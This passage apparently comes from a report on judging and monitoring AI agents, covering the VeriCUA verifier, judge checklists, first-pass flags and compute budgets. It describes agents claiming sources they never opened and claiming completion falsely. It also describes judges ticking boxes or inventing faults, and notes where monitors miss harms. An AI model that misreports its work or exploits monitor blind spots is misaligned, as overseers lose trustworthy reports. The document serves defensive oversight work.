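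The judge is Claude Opus 5, with a command line and access to the agent's code, data and logs. One of its nine rules is to search the log for every source the agent cites. In one run, the agent cited a page on Volkswagen's website as its main source for a set of ratings, but the log showed that it had never opened the page. Another rule is to check whether numbers are plausible, and to rerun a computation only if it is suspicious, takes little compute and can't be settled by reading. One agent reported a contact area of 47 square ångströms between a protein and DNA, where more than 1,000 would be normal. It had almost certainly mixed up its units, which the judge could detect without rerunning anything.

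An ordinary program then inspects the judge's report. It normally requires at least 28 faults, ten of them in the section on experiments, and at least 16,000 characters. At least 85% of the faults must include a verifiable detail, such as a line number, a file name or an exact value. The program rejects reports that repeat themselves or copy too much. When it has access to the agent's files, it also requires some quotations that match them. If a report fails, the program sends the judge a list of the shortfalls, and the judge rewrites the report.

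On 50 runs that experts had labelled, this judge found 80.7% of the types of fault the experts had found, and 85.4% of the types it reported were correct. The same model, reading only the transcript in a single call, scored 63.5% and 70.2% on the same two measures. In that call, it had neither the files nor the rules, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped. The full judge can also take 90 turns and 90 minutes per run, or three and a half hours when it needs to rerun a lot of code.

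### Real checks or box-ticking

Most of the program's requirements concern the report's form. A line number can be accurate but irrelevant. If the program reports "Execution 7 < 10", the judge needs three more faults in that section, and it may find it easiest to split one fault in two or add trivial ones. The report must also include at least 340 characters on the judge's corrections of its own mistakes, even if it made none. Fei and colleagues' list of failures by research agents includes "superficial self-review", in which an agent works through a checklist without questioning its work. A judge that uses a similar model could treat its own checklist the same way.

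The results give some evidence against box-ticking. The faults the judge reported were correct more often than those from the single call, and padding its reports with invented faults should have had the opposite effect. However, a later step drops any fault that doesn't fit one of 45 known types, so it may have removed padding before the researchers calculated the scores.

Requiring a monitor to report a minimum number of faults would work badly, because most of the runs it reviews are harmless and it would have to invent faults in them. Requiring a minimum number of checks avoids this, because a monitor can search for harm four times and truthfully report that it found nothing. The harness can confirm from the log that the monitor ran the searches, but not that they were sensible. A developer could test whether the required searches are useful by dropping one requirement at a time and measuring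 whether the monitor catches fewer deliberately planted faults.

### Looking around before writing the checklist

The order in which a judge sees evidence may also matter, since Setia and colleagues' judge made about half as many calls on desktop sessions when it also had the transcript. *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that explores the environment before it decides what to check. This verifier needs no training and is a different system from Wang and colleagues' trained judge of the same name.

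Suppose a user asks an agent to save a note on a phone. The user doesn't say where the app keeps its notes, so the verifier first looks through the installed apps, folders and databases. It then lists the requirements for success. Only the user's instruction can make a requirement mandatory, so the verifier can't fail the agent for saving the note in an unexpected folder.

The verifier marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The harness labels each piece of evidence by the tool that produced it. A saved file or a database record is "attested", while the agent's claim to have finished is "asserted". Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't by itself show that a requirement is met. The harness also rejects any finding that cites a check the verifier never ran.

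On a live machine, the verifier needs only one attested item that will last, such as a saved file, to confirm a requirement, but it needs two separate findings to mark one unmet. The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the verifier abstains. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler judges passed the run, but the verifier found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

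The table shows how often three judges accepted failed runs. The screenshot judge saw only the instruction and the final screen. The generated program was a script that a model wrote for each task without first exploring the app.

| Test environment | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
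| Desktop | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA's low rates come partly from abstaining, because the researchers counted every abstention as a rejection. It also accepted fewer of the sound runs than the generated program did, both on the desktop (71.3% against 78.1%) and in scientific software (60.0% against 72.5%). VeriCUA abstained less when it had better access. On the phone, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three failed runs in each case.

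A developer selecting good runs for training can sensibly treat an unresolved run as a failure. A monitor should be similarly cautious and pass an unresolved run to another judge or a person rather than treat it as harmless.

### Keeping judgments apart

When only a recording is available, VeriCUA makes an initial judgment from the last five screenshots and the agent's log. The harness then runs up to three separate audits of the recording without including this judgment. Each audit can make up to four calls to look for evidence of success. It must then make at least four calls, or two per mandatory requirement, to look for evidence of failure. This rule counters the habit of making only checks that confirm a hypothesis.

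If the audits can't settle the case, the initial judgment becomes the verdict. This happened with 23% of recordings on WebArena, a set of web tasks.

A verdict was more reliable when the audits agreed with the initial judgment. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recordings with human labels, 83.8% of the initial "failure" judgments were correct. When the audits also found failure, 92.7% were correct, but the audits confirmed only 29% of the initial "failure" judgments.

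Disagreements between verdicts and existing labels can show which runs need further checking. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA's verdicts with the official labels on 814 recorded runs and found 81 contradictions. They had a model from another family review these runs without seeing the verdicts or labels. Its judgment matched VeriCUA's on 51 runs and the label on 20, and was uncertain on the other ten. Reviewing a tenth of the runs therefore revealed dozens of probable errors in the labels.

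But disagreement can't reveal a fault that both judges miss. If every disagreement between the transcript judge and the state judge on Setia and colleagues' desktop sessions had gone to an investigator, it would have checked 24 sessions, 14 of them harmful. It would not have seen another 14 harms that both judges missed.

A second judgment is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. On a selection of mostly difficult phone runs, VeriCUA's best single pass agreed with the official result 79.1% of the time. Combining three similar passes raised this only to 80.9%, but adding a pass that could also view screenshots and image files raised it to 87.0%.

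### Which cases get the long investigation

VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per OSReward recording, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. But on the full set, it was right only slightly more often than a judge that used the same model in a single call (87.2% versus 87.0%).

The averages combine very different results for easy and hard cases. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call 57.0%. On the other 735, the single call must have been right about 99% of the time and VeriCUA about 94%. This contrast would be exaggerated if OSReward selected the hard cases partly because single-call judges got them wrong. VeriCUA's lead on the hard cases also falls from 13 points to 3 when measured by balanced accuracy. Even so, long investigations of the easy recordings seem to have been unnecessary and may have made the judgments less accurate.

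Since nobody labels the hard cases in advance, a monitoring system can use a low-compute first pass to choose which cases to investigate. OpenAI uses the layers of monitoring described in the first section so that people can intervene before an incident escalates.

A flag at an early stage is only a reason to look further. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, says that a flag from a similar service means the agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The service can stop a conversation when it detects a possible problem, but the agent does not wait for its actions to be reviewed, so some damage may already have happened.

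However good the investigations are, the first pass limits how many faults they can catch. Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful runs that the first pass flags, $r_2$ the share of harmful runs that an investigation recognises, and $q$ the share of unflagged runs that the system investigates at random. The overall recall is:

$$\text{recall}=r_1r_2+(1-r_1)\,q\,r_2$$

If the system investigates only flagged runs, $q$ is zero and recall can't exceed $r_1$. The transcript judge in Setia and colleagues' browser test caught only 23% of the harms, so even a perfect investigator would miss the other 77% if it saw only the runs the judge flagged.

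Investigating flagged runs mainly removes false alarms, and it can also lead the monitor to dismiss correct flags. To catch more harm, a developer has to flag more runs, give the first pass better evidence, or investigate some unflagged runs.

### From one finding to a fixed check

An investigation that takes a lot of work can be worthwhile if the developer turns its finding into a quick check for every later run. In the email example at the start, a judge found that a mailing group included an outside address. A program could now expand the recipient group of every email with an attachment and flag any outside address. It would complete this check every time, regardless of the agent's account of what it did.

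VeriCUA already writes small checks of this kind. Each one runs read-only queries and tests the results, for example "list the new videos and confirm that there is exactly one". Writing these checks takes about half of the 100 seconds needed for a pass on the phone. VeriCUA can reuse them when an agent repeats the task, as long as the app still stores its data in a compatible way.

The developer should first run a new check on the case that inspired it and on similar harmless cases, because a faulty fixed check will make the same mistake every time. In the desktop test, VeriCUA appeared to accept 28 failed runs, but the benchmark's own fixed program had wrongly failed about 18 of them.

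A fixed check can also be too narrow. A check of email recipients won't detect a slide deck that the agent shares through a public link. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that building tests from internal failures, as OpenAI did, can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem. He warns that developers who only patch one marginal issue after another are "sitting on a time bomb". In the email case, the underlying problem is that private data reached someone outside the company, so a better check would also cover links, uploads and shared folders.

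### Sharing one budget

Suppose a developer has 50,000 units of compute to review 10,000 runs, 200 of them harmful. Reading a transcript uses 1 unit and an investigation uses 40, roughly the ratio between one call by a simpler judge and VeriCUA on OSReward. Reading flags 67% of harmful runs and 7% of harmless ones, as the transcript judge did on desktop sessions. We assume an investigation correctly identifies 90% of harmful runs and mislabels 2% of harmless ones as harmful.

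| Plan | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Units spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investigate 1,250 runs at random | 23 | 25 | 50,000 |
| Read every transcript and report every flag | 134 | 686 | 10,000 |
| Read every transcript and investigate every flag | 121 | 14 | 42,800 |
| The same, plus 180 unflagged runs at random | 122 | 17 | 50,000 |
| The same, with a fixed check and 115 unflagged runs at random | 139 | 16 | 50,000 |

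Investigating the flags dismisses 13 correct ones but removes nearly all the false alarms. With the losses used earlier, 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, this lowers the total loss from wrong verdicts from about 10,000 to 8,000. Whether this reduction justifies the 32,800 extra units depends on their price.

The 180 random investigations catch only about one more harmful run on average, but they have a 69% chance of catching at least one that the reader missed. The last row shows how a developer could use such a discovery. It assumes that a fixed check uses 0.1 units per run and flags 20 of the 66 harmful runs that the reader missed, along with 20 harmless ones. Running the check on everything uses 1,000 units, as much as 25 investigations. Using those units for 25 more random investigations instead would catch an average of 0.16 harmful runs.

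The developer should set aside part of the budget for random investigations before allocating any to flags. If the reader's false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 9%, reading every transcript and investigating every flag would take 50,640 units, leaving nothing for random investigations. The system would then stop checking for problems the reader had missed just as the reader was becoming less reliable. The developer could keep the random investigations going by leaving some flags for later or sending them straight to a person.
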